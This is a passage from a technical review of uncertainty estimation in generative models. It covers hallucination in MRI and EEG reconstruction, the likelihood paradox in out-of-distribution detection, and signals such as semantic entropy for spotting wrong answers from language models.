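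The paper's main theorem covers consistent methods that return only realistic signals. If all the reconstructions for a measurement lie within a distance $\eta$ of one another, and $\eta$ is less than half the diameter of the feasible set, then the method hallucinates for at least one possible true signal. In that case, every reconstruction is within $\eta$ of the same false signal. The theorem also covers methods whose output barely changes when the noise in the measurement changes. So neither a narrow spread nor stability under noise proves that a reconstruction is correct.

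The theorem guarantees that such a signal exists but not that it is common. Suppose that 1% of the patients with a particular measurement have scan B. An exact sampler will then return B in 1% of its draws, and a set of 20 draws will contain no B 82% of the time, so the uncertainty map will usually be blank where the cyst could be. The model's probabilities are exactly right across all patients, but its uncertainty is still low for a patient who has the cyst. A better sampler or a larger ensemble would not change this.

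Under the same theory, a consistent method can hallucinate a detail only if the detail changes the measurement by at most twice the noise level, and the detail can't be larger than the diameter of the feasible set.

To find out whether medically relevant details are this hard to see, Iagaru and colleagues edited brain MRI scans. They took a detail from one scan, removed the part that an eightfold-accelerated scanner would detect, and blended the rest into another scan. The added blood vessels and pineal cyst still looked realistic, but a standard reconstruction network showed neither. A mass lost much of its appearance in the same procedure because the scanner would detect a good part of it. A method consistent with the measurement could therefore not have invented or hidden the mass unnoticed.

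They also trained a network to sharpen blurred handwritten digits, and it turned a 4 into a 9. They blurred the false 9, made 50 versions with different noise, and sharpened each one. Every result was closer to the 9 than to the true 4, so repeating the reconstruction with new noise would have given the user false confidence. The training data contained no 4s, so a wrong prior probably contributed.

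### Separating lost information from noise

A better scanner reduces noise, but it can't reveal a part of the signal that it never records. Guo, Deng and Grover (2026), in *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models*, therefore split the signal in a linear inverse problem into a part $\alpha$ that affects the measurement and a part $\beta$ that does not. The model can only infer $\beta$ from its usual relation to $\alpha$ in the training data. The uncertainty about $\beta$ is

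$$\mathrm{Var}(\beta\mid y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\beta\mid\alpha)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\beta\mid\alpha]\big)$$

where the outer averages run over the values of $\alpha$ that are plausible given $y$. The term with the expectation outside is the intrinsic ambiguity, which would remain even if one knew $\alpha$ exactly. The last term comes from noise in the measurement of $\alpha$. If $\beta$ equals $\alpha$ plus an independent variation with variance 4, and noise leaves $\alpha$ uncertain with variance 1, the total is 5. A perfect measurement of $\alpha$ would reduce it to 4 and no further.

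Guo and colleagues showed this on knee MRI scans that kept a quarter of the frequencies. As they added noise, the total uncertainty about the unrecorded part rose, while the intrinsic ambiguity stayed flat.

Their formula is again the law of total covariance, but with $\alpha$ in the role that the network's weights play in the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Here the model is fixed, so both terms are aleatoric by the usual definition. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) instead counts lost information and a wrong prior as epistemic, and only measurement noise as aleatoric. An ensemble can miss epistemic uncertainty in this sense, because its networks need not disagree if they have all learned the same relation between $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

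A model can also get the intrinsic ambiguity badly wrong without losing accuracy. Guo and colleagues simulated EEG recordings with 60 sensors on the scalp and 4,699 possible sources in the brain. They compared two systems that differed only in the model for $\beta$. One used a diffusion model and the other a variational autoencoder, with the same model for $\alpha$ in both. Their average reconstructions were almost equally good, correlating with the truth at 0.698 and 0.693. The diffusion model's uncertainty was highest in deep and central regions, where EEG is known to be less sensitive, while the autoencoder's was low everywhere.

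The accuracy scores could not show this because they were computed from the average of 200 samples, which can be the same whether the samples are spread widely or narrowly. Guo and colleagues therefore checked how the true strength of $\beta$ ranked among the strengths of the samples. If a model is calibrated, every rank is equally likely. For the autoencoder, the true strength ranked near the top too often, so its samples were too weak. The diffusion model's samples were too strong, even though its uncertainty map looked plausible.

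A wrong prior is hardest to detect when it concerns the part the scanner doesn't record. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ each have mean 0 and variance 1 in the training data, with a correlation of 0.99. A noiseless scan of a new patient shows $\alpha=1$, so the model predicts 0.99 for $\beta$ with a standard deviation of 0.14. But disease has changed the usual relation in this patient, and $\beta$ is −1. The error is 14 times the reported standard deviation. Unlike the measurement of 10 in the first example, a measurement of 1 is ordinary, so its probability doesn't indicate an error.

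Wang and Bouman encountered a mild form of this with M87*. They could not tell from the real observations whether the prior was wrong about the ring's shape, because the telescope data are not very sensitive to whether the ring is stretched into an ellipse.

### Errors that all the models share

An ensemble's disagreement reveals only the errors on which its members differ. Suppose each network's error has a variance of 100, and the errors of any two networks have a correlation of 0.9. The variance of the disagreement is then $100\times(1-0.9)=10$, while the average of $M$ networks has an error variance of

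$$100\left(0.9+\frac{0.1}{M}\right)$$

With five networks, the typical disagreement among them is 3.2 and the typical error of their average is 9.6. With a hundred, the error is still 9.5. Adding networks makes the estimate of the disagreement more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the error.

Networks can acquire the same error in many ways. They may learn from the same simulator or the same hospital's patients, and they usually share an architecture and a sampler. Training each network on a different part of the dataset makes them vary more, but none of them can learn about a disease that isn't in the dataset.

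There is little direct evidence on generative models, and the size of the problem in practice is largely unknown. The five CT fits by Zhao, Xu and colleagues shared most of their squared error, but none of the fits used a generative model. Young's proof about vanishing disagreement shows that the problem is possible but doesn't establish how common it is.

One alternative is to vary the measurements instead of the network. *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2025) reconstructs the same object from different subsets of its measurements and checks how much the results vary. In preliminary tests with a prior trained only on images of the digit 0, both the variation and the reconstruction error were higher for the other nine digits. This method can expose an error that a whole ensemble shares, provided the measurements conflict with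 the prior. It would fail for the patient whose $\beta$ is −1, because every subset of the scan lacks the same information.

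## Can generative models recognise inputs unlike their training data?

In the Gaussian example, the low probability of a measurement of 10 revealed that it did not fit the model, but the posterior variance did not. A simple detector based on this idea flags any input with a low likelihood (probability density) under the model, but it often fails badly on images because some unfamiliar images get higher likelihoods than familiar ones.

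### House numbers and photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow is a normalising flow, an invertible network that turns Gaussian noise into images and gives every image an exact likelihood. They then tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and repeated the experiment with pictures of clothes (FashionMNIST) and handwritten digits (MNIST). The table gives bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

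| Training data | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST clothes | 2.96 | 1.83 (digits) |

The gap is about one bit for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so the density of a house-number image is higher by a factor of around $2^{3300}$.

A variational autoencoder and PixelCNN, which generates an image one pixel at a time, behaved the same way. But when Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on house numbers, it correctly gave the photographs lower likelihoods, so flagging high likelihoods instead would not fix the detector. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Averaging the likelihoods from five separately trained models made almost no difference.

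A diffusion model can assign a high likelihood to an unfamiliar image and also denoise it accurately. The usual lower bound on the model's log-likelihood is, apart from minor terms, the negative of a weighted average of the squared error in the predicted noise. Images with higher likelihoods are therefore generally ones that the model denoises more accurately. A model trained on CIFAR-10 may well denoise house numbers better than photographs of dogs. Low uncertainty for the house numbers would then correctly indicate a small error, but it would not show that the input was unfamiliar.

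### High density with almost no probability

A model trained on CIFAR-10 does not generate house numbers, even though it gives them a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. This is possible because the probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume, so a region with very high density can have hardly any probability if its volume is small enough.

A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all its samples lie about 55 units away. Fewer than one in a hundred trillion lies within 50 units. Nalisnick and colleagues explain their result similarly, noting that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's pixel values vary less, so its images lie closer to the centre.

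Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, look instead at the number of directions in which the data vary. In their example, the familiar data form a thin sheet in three-dimensional space, and the unfamiliar data form a thread far away from it. The sheet is wide in two directions and the thread in only one. Suppose the wide directions have a standard deviation of $w$ and the thin ones of $\varepsilon$, and the model gives the thread a small fraction $\delta$ of its probability. Comparing the densities at the two centres gives

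$$\frac{p(\text{thread})}{p(\text{sheet})}\approx\delta\,\frac{w}{\varepsilon}$$

With $w=1$, $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $\delta=0.001$, the thread has ten times the density, but only one sample in 1,000 comes from it.

The effect can be far larger for images. If the unfamiliar data vary in $k$ fewer directions, the ratio becomes $\delta\,(w/\varepsilon)^k$. Suppose $k$ is 100 and the wide directions are ten times as wide as the thin ones. The model could then give the unfamiliar images a total probability of $10^{-50}$, so low that it would practically never generate one, and still give them $10^{50}$ times the density of familiar images.

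This also explains why the paradox does not occur when the familiar and unfamiliar images are swapped. If the unfamiliar images varied in more directions than the familiar ones, a high density would add up to a large probability, and the model would generate such images.

### Local intrinsic dimension

A data point's local intrinsic dimension (LID) is the number of directions in which it can change slightly and still fit the distribution. It is 2 for a point on the sheet and 1 for a point on the thread. Kamkari and colleagues estimate the LID from the trained model because they don't have nearby examples of the unfamiliar data.

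For a flow, the local intrinsic dimension (LID) can be estimated from the Jacobian of the map from noise to image. The Jacobian's singular values measure how strongly the map stretches or squeezes a small step in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The model's images barely vary in directions with singular values near zero, so the LID is the number of singular values above a threshold.

For a diffusion model, they add a little noise to the image many times and compute the score for each noisy version. Close to a sheet of data, the score points straight back towards it. The collected scores therefore cover only the directions that lead off the sheet, and subtracting the number of those directions from the total number of dimensions gives the LID. In the three-dimensional example, all the scores near the sheet lie along one line, so its LID is 3 − 1 = 2. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation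 for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (Font-Quer Roset, Mohan and Scaife, 2025) reports that, for handwritten digits, an earlier version of this method gave a LID of 66 for a 1 and 152 for a 9.

When the noise is very weak, the posterior variance of the whole image equals the noise variance times the LID. This is because an ideal denoiser removes the noise that points off the sheet but can't distinguish noise along the sheet from real variation, so the trace of its Jacobian equals the LID. If a model has learned a lower LID around simple unfamiliar images than around familiar ones, the unfamiliar images will therefore have a lower posterior variance.

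### Combining dimension with likelihood

Kamkari and colleagues accept an input as familiar only if its likelihood and its LID are both high. They still reject inputs with a low likelihood. They also reject inputs with a high likelihood but a low LID, because the model puts very little probability around them. The table gives the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity faces.

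| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Flow, likelihood only | Flow, two-part rule | Diffusion, likelihood only | Diffusion, two-part rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The rule turns a detector that was almost always wrong about house numbers into a good one, but it remains weak on faces. It also preserves the good result in the last row, which some older remedies do not. One of them, which compares the likelihood with that from a second model, reached only 0.302 for the flow trained on SVHN.

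These AUROCs somewhat overstate how well the rule would work in practice. For each false-alarm rate, Kamkari and colleagues use the best pair of thresholds, which a user could find only with examples of the unfamiliar data. Choosing thresholds this way also means the rule can't score worse than likelihood alone, because the two are identical when the LID threshold is zero.

The LID estimates are also uncertain. Kamkari and colleagues note that their diffusion estimates differ greatly from those of established methods, and that their rule probably works because it needs only the ranking of the estimates. A later estimator, FLIPD, ranked points correctly on every artificial dataset in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024). But Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, note that the original proof that it is correct covered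 only data on flat surfaces.

A low LID alone, without the likelihood, is not a reliable sign of an unfamiliar input. Font-Quer Roset and colleagues trained a diffusion model on images of radio galaxies and found the highest LIDs for the galaxies that a separate classifier judged least like a small labelled subset. These galaxies were not unfamiliar to the diffusion model, which had trained on the full collection. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that hallucinated images also have a higher LID than correct ones. It attributes this to directions of variation that should not exist, such as a changing number of fingers. Filtering out bad generated images would therefore mean rejecting high LIDs, not the low ones that the rule for simple unfamiliar inputs rejects.

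### Why simple images get high densities

The geometric account shows how a model can give images of house numbers a high density without generating them. It doesn't explain why training leads to that density.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, attributed part of the paradox to the single Gaussian from which flows and variational autoencoders usually start. Pictures of clothes fall into separate groups, and a model that turns one Gaussian into several groups leaves areas of high density between them. Models trained on trousers and trainers gave handwritten digits much lower likelihoods when the starting distribution had two peaks. But with a single Gaussian, the paradox remained even for a model trained only on trousers, so the separate groups can't be the whole cause.

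More recent experiments suggest that models' tendency to assign higher densities to simple images depends surprisingly little on the training data. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several kinds of network. Images that compress to smaller JPEG files tended to get higher densities, with Spearman correlations of 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.90 for PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN. They then trained models on only the lowest-density image in the training set. Glow's ranking of the test images still correlated at 0.84 to 0.89 with its ranking after full training, but for PixelCNN++ the correlation was only 0.13.

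Lu and colleagues also tested the variance explanation. They added a tiny amount of noise to the house numbers, which raised their pixel variance from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. Glow's likelihoods for the house numbers nevertheless fell below those for the CIFAR-10 photographs, so the difference in variance can't explain the paradox. The geometric account fits this result better, because even a small step outside a very thin region lowers the density sharply. Lu and colleagues regard the cause as an open problem.

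Researchers are still proposing remedies. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises earlier ones for relying on only one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim (2026) disturbs each input more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of familiar images, so that familiar inputs again receive higher likelihoods than unfamiliar ones. This order held even when the flow received only noise in place of the image, so much of the signal probably comes from the comparison with the stored images rather than from what the flow has learned.

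### The encoder's uncertainty in a variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder's encoder returns a distribution over codes for each input, but this distribution is not always wider for unfamiliar inputs, so its width can fail as a warning. Catoni, Martos and colleagues (2024), in *Remedying Uncertainty Representations in Visual Inference Through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders*, measured the width as the standard deviation averaged over the code's components. For a model trained on handwritten digits, the width stayed low on images with shuffled pixels and on images from other collections. The model reconstructed these images as if they were digits, so its errors were large even though its uncertainty was low. With chest X-rays, the width hardly changed as the researchers blurred an image or added noise until it was unrecognisable.

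A simple case shows why. Suppose the code is one number $z$ with a prior variance of 1, the decoder multiplies it by a fixed pattern of strength $a$, and the pixels have noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(z\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+a^2/\sigma^2}$$

As in the Gaussian example, the variance does not depend on the input, so the width is the same for a digit and a shuffled image. Real decoders are nonlinear, so $a$ depends on the code. If the encoder maps an unfamiliar image to a code where the decoder's output changes quickly, $a$ is large and the width shrinks. The encoder is a network trained only on familiar images, so training does not determine the width it outputs for unfamiliar ones.

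Catoni and colleagues' explaining-away variant adds one more code component, a scale $s$ that multiplies the decoder's entire output. In the simple case, with $s$ known, the variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(z\mid x,s)=\frac{1}{1+s^2a^2/\sigma^2}$$

If $a^2/\sigma^2$ is 99, the standard deviation of $z$ is 0.1 when $s=1$, 0.71 when $s=0.1$ and 1 when $s=0$. A small $s$ means the image contains little the model can use, so the standard deviation of $z$ approaches that of the prior.

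For a linear decoder, Catoni and colleagues show that $s$ rises with the contrast of the image and with the similarity between the image and its reconstruction. A poorly reconstructed image therefore gets a small $s$ and a wide distribution, which makes the width a better guide to reconstruction error. But low contrast also widens the distribution, so a faint picture of a familiar object can get the same width as a high-contrast picture of an unfamiliar one.

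In tests, the width rose for shuffled, foreign and corrupted images. When the researchers blended two different digits, it peaked in 44 of 45 pairs, compared with 14 for the standard model. Neither dropout nor a training method that draws several codes per image produced the same improvement. The variant needed about 10% more training time on natural image patches.

A separate problem affects the uncertainty of decoders that predict a mean and a variance for each pixel. Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022) explain in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* that the likelihood of such a model has no upper limit. If the model reproduces a pixel exactly, such as a background pixel that is always black, halving the predicted standard deviation doubles the density there. Training therefore pushes the variance towards zero, a failure known as variance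 collapse. Many developers fix the variance in advance or set a minimum, but the resulting value is a poor guide to the error.

Segonne and colleagues instead generated artificial codes just outside the region that the training images occupy, and trained the decoder to return a preset, higher variance there. After they also readjusted the encoder to the test images, the model separated digits from clothes well. On colour images, the correction lowered the likelihood of familiar data.

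### Densities in a space of features

Density also depends on how the data are described. If a quantity is usually small and rarely large, its small values have a higher density than its large ones. Replacing each value with its percentile gives every value the same density, although the underlying data are unchanged. An image with low density in pixel space therefore need not have low density when described another way.

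Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that flagging inputs with low density is the best possible way to detect unfamiliar data if that data is spread evenly over the space. To test whether features suit this method better than pixels, they trained a diffusion model on the features of an image classifier. The table compares the AUROC of the model's density with that of a much simpler score, the distance to the nearest training examples in the same feature space. "Near" data resemble the training images more closely than "far" data do.

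| Training data | Density, near | Density, far | Distance, near | Distance, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

(CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 contain 100 and 200 object classes.) For the model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for house numbers was 0.93, so the paradox disappeared for this pair. But the simple distance did better than the density in every column. On ImageNet-200, the density was barely better than chance for near data. A single Gaussian fitted to the features also did better than the density there, which suggests that the diffusion model had not learned the density well. As with the CLIP features used to filter generated images, part of any success comes from a second network, in this case one trained with class labels.

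As with requests in inverse design, inputs far from the training data were easier to detect than those close to it. These scores don't measure whether a model would handle an input badly. For example, a classifier's features may place a sketch of a dog far from all photographs of dogs, even if the classifier still labels it correctly.

### Judging the input together with the prediction

A user often cares less about whether the input is unfamiliar than about whether the prediction is wrong. Raonic, Mishra and Lanthaler (2026), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, therefore include the prediction in the likelihood. One network predicts an output $\hat y$ from an input $x$, for example the later state of a fluid from its initial state. A separate diffusion model learns the distribution of correct input-output pairs and then computes the likelihood of the pair $(x,\hat y)$. Its logarithm has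 two parts:

$$\log p(x,\hat y)=\log p(x)+\log p(\hat y\mid x)$$

The joint likelihood of an input and a prediction has one term for how familiar the input is and another for how well the prediction fits it. Raonic and colleagues argue that errors should be small where this likelihood is high, because if training has made the average error small, large errors can occur only where the training data are rare. They describe the argument as heuristic, so the relation between likelihood and error needs testing in each application.

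One test sorted predictions into four groups, by whether the joint likelihood was high or low and whether the error was small or large. An unfamiliar input with a small error counted as a false alarm, and a familiar input with a large error counted as a miss. The AUROC for detecting large errors was 0.94 for a wave equation, at least 0.99 for two fluid-flow tasks and a humidity forecast, and 0.81 for outlining brain tumours.

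In one of the fluid-flow experiments, the likelihood of the input alone did much worse than the joint likelihood of the input and prediction. It showed no clear relation to error across the datasets, and the dataset with the highest input likelihoods had large errors. Several other diffusion-based scores worked nearly as well as the joint likelihood when Raonic and colleagues applied them to both the input and the prediction, with average AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93 compared with 0.945. Including the prediction therefore seems to matter more than the choice of score.

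An experiment with CIFAR-10 shows that classifiers can also misclassify familiar inputs. The researchers removed 90% of the training pictures of trucks, and the classifier became least accurate on trucks. It also recognised fewer than 60% of cats, although it had trained on thousands of them. The average joint likelihood was low for both classes. However, the researchers gave the diffusion model labels drawn at random from the classifier's predicted probabilities, so the low likelihood partly reflected the classifier's own uncertainty.

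In some of the tests, the less familiar inputs also had larger errors. The humidity model was trained on data from South America, and its forecasts were worst for Africa and Asia, which also had the lowest joint likelihoods. A score based only on the continent would get a good AUROC when data from these continents are mixed. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that the method finds regions where the forecasts are poor than that it finds the worst forecasts within a region.

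The method can also miss an error when the usual relation between input and output has changed. For the patient whose disease reversed the relation between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the scan and the wrong prediction still resemble a typical training pair, so a diffusion model trained on the same data would give them a high joint likelihood.

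## Does uncertainty flag wrong answers from language models?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the program always takes the most probable token.

Many questions have a known answer, so researchers can mark the model's answers right or wrong and use AUROC to measure how well its uncertainty picks out the wrong ones.

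### The entropy of the next token

The simplest signal is the entropy of the probabilities $p_v$ that the model gives to the possible tokens $v$ at one step:

$$h=-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v$$

If one token has 99% of the probability and another has 1%, the entropy is 0.06. If each has 50%, it is 0.69.

The usual score for an answer is the average entropy of its tokens. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, argue that the average discards information. A sentence with a wrong date, for example, might have one very uncertain token among many certain ones. They therefore combine the mean entropy $\bar h$ with the maximum $h_{\max}$:

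$$\mathrm{CES}=\sqrt{F(\bar h)\,F(h_{\max})}$$

$F(z)$ is the share of tokens in correct answers that have an entropy of at most $z$. An answer whose mean token entropy is at the 70th percentile and whose maximum is at the 99th scores 0.83.

They tested ten models on eight sets of questions. Even after they removed the difference in means, the distributions of token entropy for right and wrong answers had significantly different shapes in all 80 combinations of model and question set. But with so many tokens, even a small difference is significant, and this one was of little use for detecting wrong answers. The score's AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.79 for Llama-3-8B and between 0.62 and 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. On every set of questions, it was within about 0.02 of the AUROC for the plain average.

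Token entropy also mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model may be equally likely to answer "Paris" or "The capital is Paris", which makes the first token uncertain even though both answers mean the same thing.

### Disagreement in meaning

Semantic entropy avoids this problem by comparing whole answers. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues applied it to hallucinations in *Nature* in 2024. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) follows the 2024 method in three steps:

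1. Sample five answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if a second network judges that each implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups' shares.

Like the kernel entropy of generated speech, the result is higher when the samples differ more.

If the answers are numbers, researchers can simply count how often each one occurs. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, call this answer entropy. In their example, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, and the question is how many bolts it takes in total. Two sampled answers say 3 and one says 4, so the answer entropy is

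$$-\tfrac23\ln\tfrac23-\tfrac13\ln\tfrac13\approx0.64$$

It would be 0 if all three agreed and 1.10 if all three differed. (The paper prints 0.275 because it uses base-10 logarithms, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

How well semantic entropy works depends heavily on the task. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The AUROC was 0.75 on TriviaQA, which has trivia questions, but only 0.51 on GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. The model got few GSM8K problems right, so the test had few correct answers to compare with the wrong ones. The probability of the whole answer, which needs no extra samples, had a higher AUROC on both, at 0.85 and 0.61. For GPT-4o-mini, semantic entropy also had a lower AUROC than the score by Villani and colleagues on all eight sets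 of questions.

### Adding noise inside the network

All these samples come from one fixed set of weights, so their spread is aleatoric, even when the question has only one right answer and the model hasn't learned it. The closest equivalent to sampling from a posterior over parameters is to change the network slightly for each answer.

Liu and colleagues do this by adding noise to the activations, the intermediate values the network computes while producing each token. They draw a vector of random numbers between 0 and a small maximum, such as 0.07, and add it in roughly the top third of the layers. They keep the vector the same for the whole answer, which has about the same effect as changing some of the network's weights. They also use the same vector in every chosen layer, because independent noise might partly cancel out. They generate ten answers this way, each with new noise, and compute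 the answer entropy.

The table gives the AUROC for detecting when the most common of the ten answers is wrong, first without noise and then with it. The temperature was 0.5 in both cases. The models wrote out their reasoning for GSM8K and for CSQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense.

| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.59 → 0.62 | 0.69 → 0.69 |
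| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.77 → 0.78 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.66 → 0.73 | 0.75 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.80 | 0.76 → 0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.71 → 0.72 | 0.74 → 0.75 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.73 → 0.75 |

Noise helped most on GSM8K and hardly at all on TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because uncertainty accumulates over the steps of a written solution, while a trivia answer is only a few words long.

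More randomness alone does not explain the gain. For Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 without noise did not improve detection, but adding noise at 0.8 did. Answer entropy from noise alone also correlated with answer entropy from ordinary sampling at only 0.58, so the two contain partly different information.

However, the link to a posterior over parameters is loose. The researchers chose the noise level that worked best on validation questions, and no calculation shows that the disturbed networks fit the training data equally well. Like the score for molecules, this score may mainly measure how sensitive the output is to small disturbances.

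### Distance to a different token

One can also calculate how large a disturbance would change the next token. The last layer of a language model multiplies a feature vector $z$ by a weight vector $w_v$ for each token and adds a constant $b_v$. The token with the highest result, called its logit, is the most probable. For a top token $a$ and an alternative $c$, the shortest distance that $z$ must move before $c$ draws level is

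$$D_c=\frac{(w_a-w_c)^\top z+b_a-b_c}{\lVert w_a-w_c\rVert}$$

The numerator is the top token's lead, and the denominator is how quickly that lead can shrink as $z$ moves. Two alternatives can therefore have the same probability but different distances. For example, if both trail by 2 and their weight vectors differ from the top token's by lengths of 1 and 4, their distances are 2 and 0.5. A small disturbance could then be enough for the second alternative to overtake the top token, but not for the first.

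Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, adapted this measure from image classifiers. They average the distance over the most likely alternatives, adjust it for the length of $z$, and average again over all the tokens in the answer. They treat a short distance as a sign that the answer may be wrong. The table compares the measure's AUROC with those of semantic entropy and perplexity. Perplexity is high when the tokens in the answer had low probabilities. AQuA is another set of mathematics problems.

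| Model | Score | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Distance | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Perplexity | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Distance | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The comparison puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage because it had only three samples per question. The distance needs only one answer and added about 2% to generation time. For Llama-3.2-3B, the ten noisy answers gave a higher AUROC on GSM8K (0.83) and CSQA (0.73), though that test evaluated the majority answer instead of a single one. Liu and colleagues note that the distance can lose its advantage on short answers like those in TriviaQA.

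### Wrong answers that the model repeats

All these signals depend on the model being uncertain when it is wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined errors that a model repeats consistently. They took the model's answer at temperature zero and sampled 15 more. If all 16 meant the same thing and were wrong, they called the error self-consistent. They then measured how well several signals separated correct answers from self-consistent errors and, separately, from other errors. The ranges cover four models with 7 to 14 billion weights, tested on TriviaQA and a set of science questions.

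| Signal | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The poor result for semantic entropy follows almost from the definition. If every sample agrees, the entropy is zero, and no correct answer can have a lower one. When a share $q$ of the correct answers also has zero entropy, the ties count as half and the AUROC is $q/2$, which is never above 0.5. (The measured values vary more than this, presumably because the score used its own ten samples.)

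The trained classifier learns from answers already marked right or wrong, so it is not a measure of uncertainty. But its result shows that the activations contain information about these errors that the uncertainty scores do not.

Self-consistent errors become a larger share of all errors as models improve. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

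A change in the mix of errors can lower a detector's AUROC even if the detector works just as well on each kind. Suppose semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.9 for errors that vary between samples and 0.45 for self-consistent ones. If a model makes 30 varying errors and 10 self-consistent ones, the overall AUROC is 0.79. If a better model makes 10 of each, the AUROC drops to 0.68. Ou and colleagues did not see such a decline. Many scores worked better on the larger models in their test, but the models they compared by size had only 1 to 4 billion weights.

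Some of these errors probably come from the training text. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that many people get wrong because of misconceptions. On these questions, *The Confidence Manifold* found an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy. If the training text repeats a misconception often enough, the model can learn it as firmly as a fact. Drawing more samples would not reveal the mistake, just as comparing the members of an ensemble does not reveal an error they all share.

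Models also make confident errors on questions they can answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then put a harmless introduction before each question, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the answer became wrong. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) later repeated this with 56 everyday prompts. Both studies measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the second most likely one, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold for certainty where it best separated right answers from wrong ones.

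In the later study, between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers were on the "certain" side of the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. The study left out questions that the model couldn't answer in the first place, so these are not shares of all errors. Some wrong answers would also fall on the "certain" side of any threshold that doesn't perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones.

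However, confident errors tended to occur on the same questions under different prompts. When confidence was measured by first-token probability, Mistral-7B's confident errors on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, overlapped by 41% on average between two prompts. Random sets of wrong answers overlapped by 14%.

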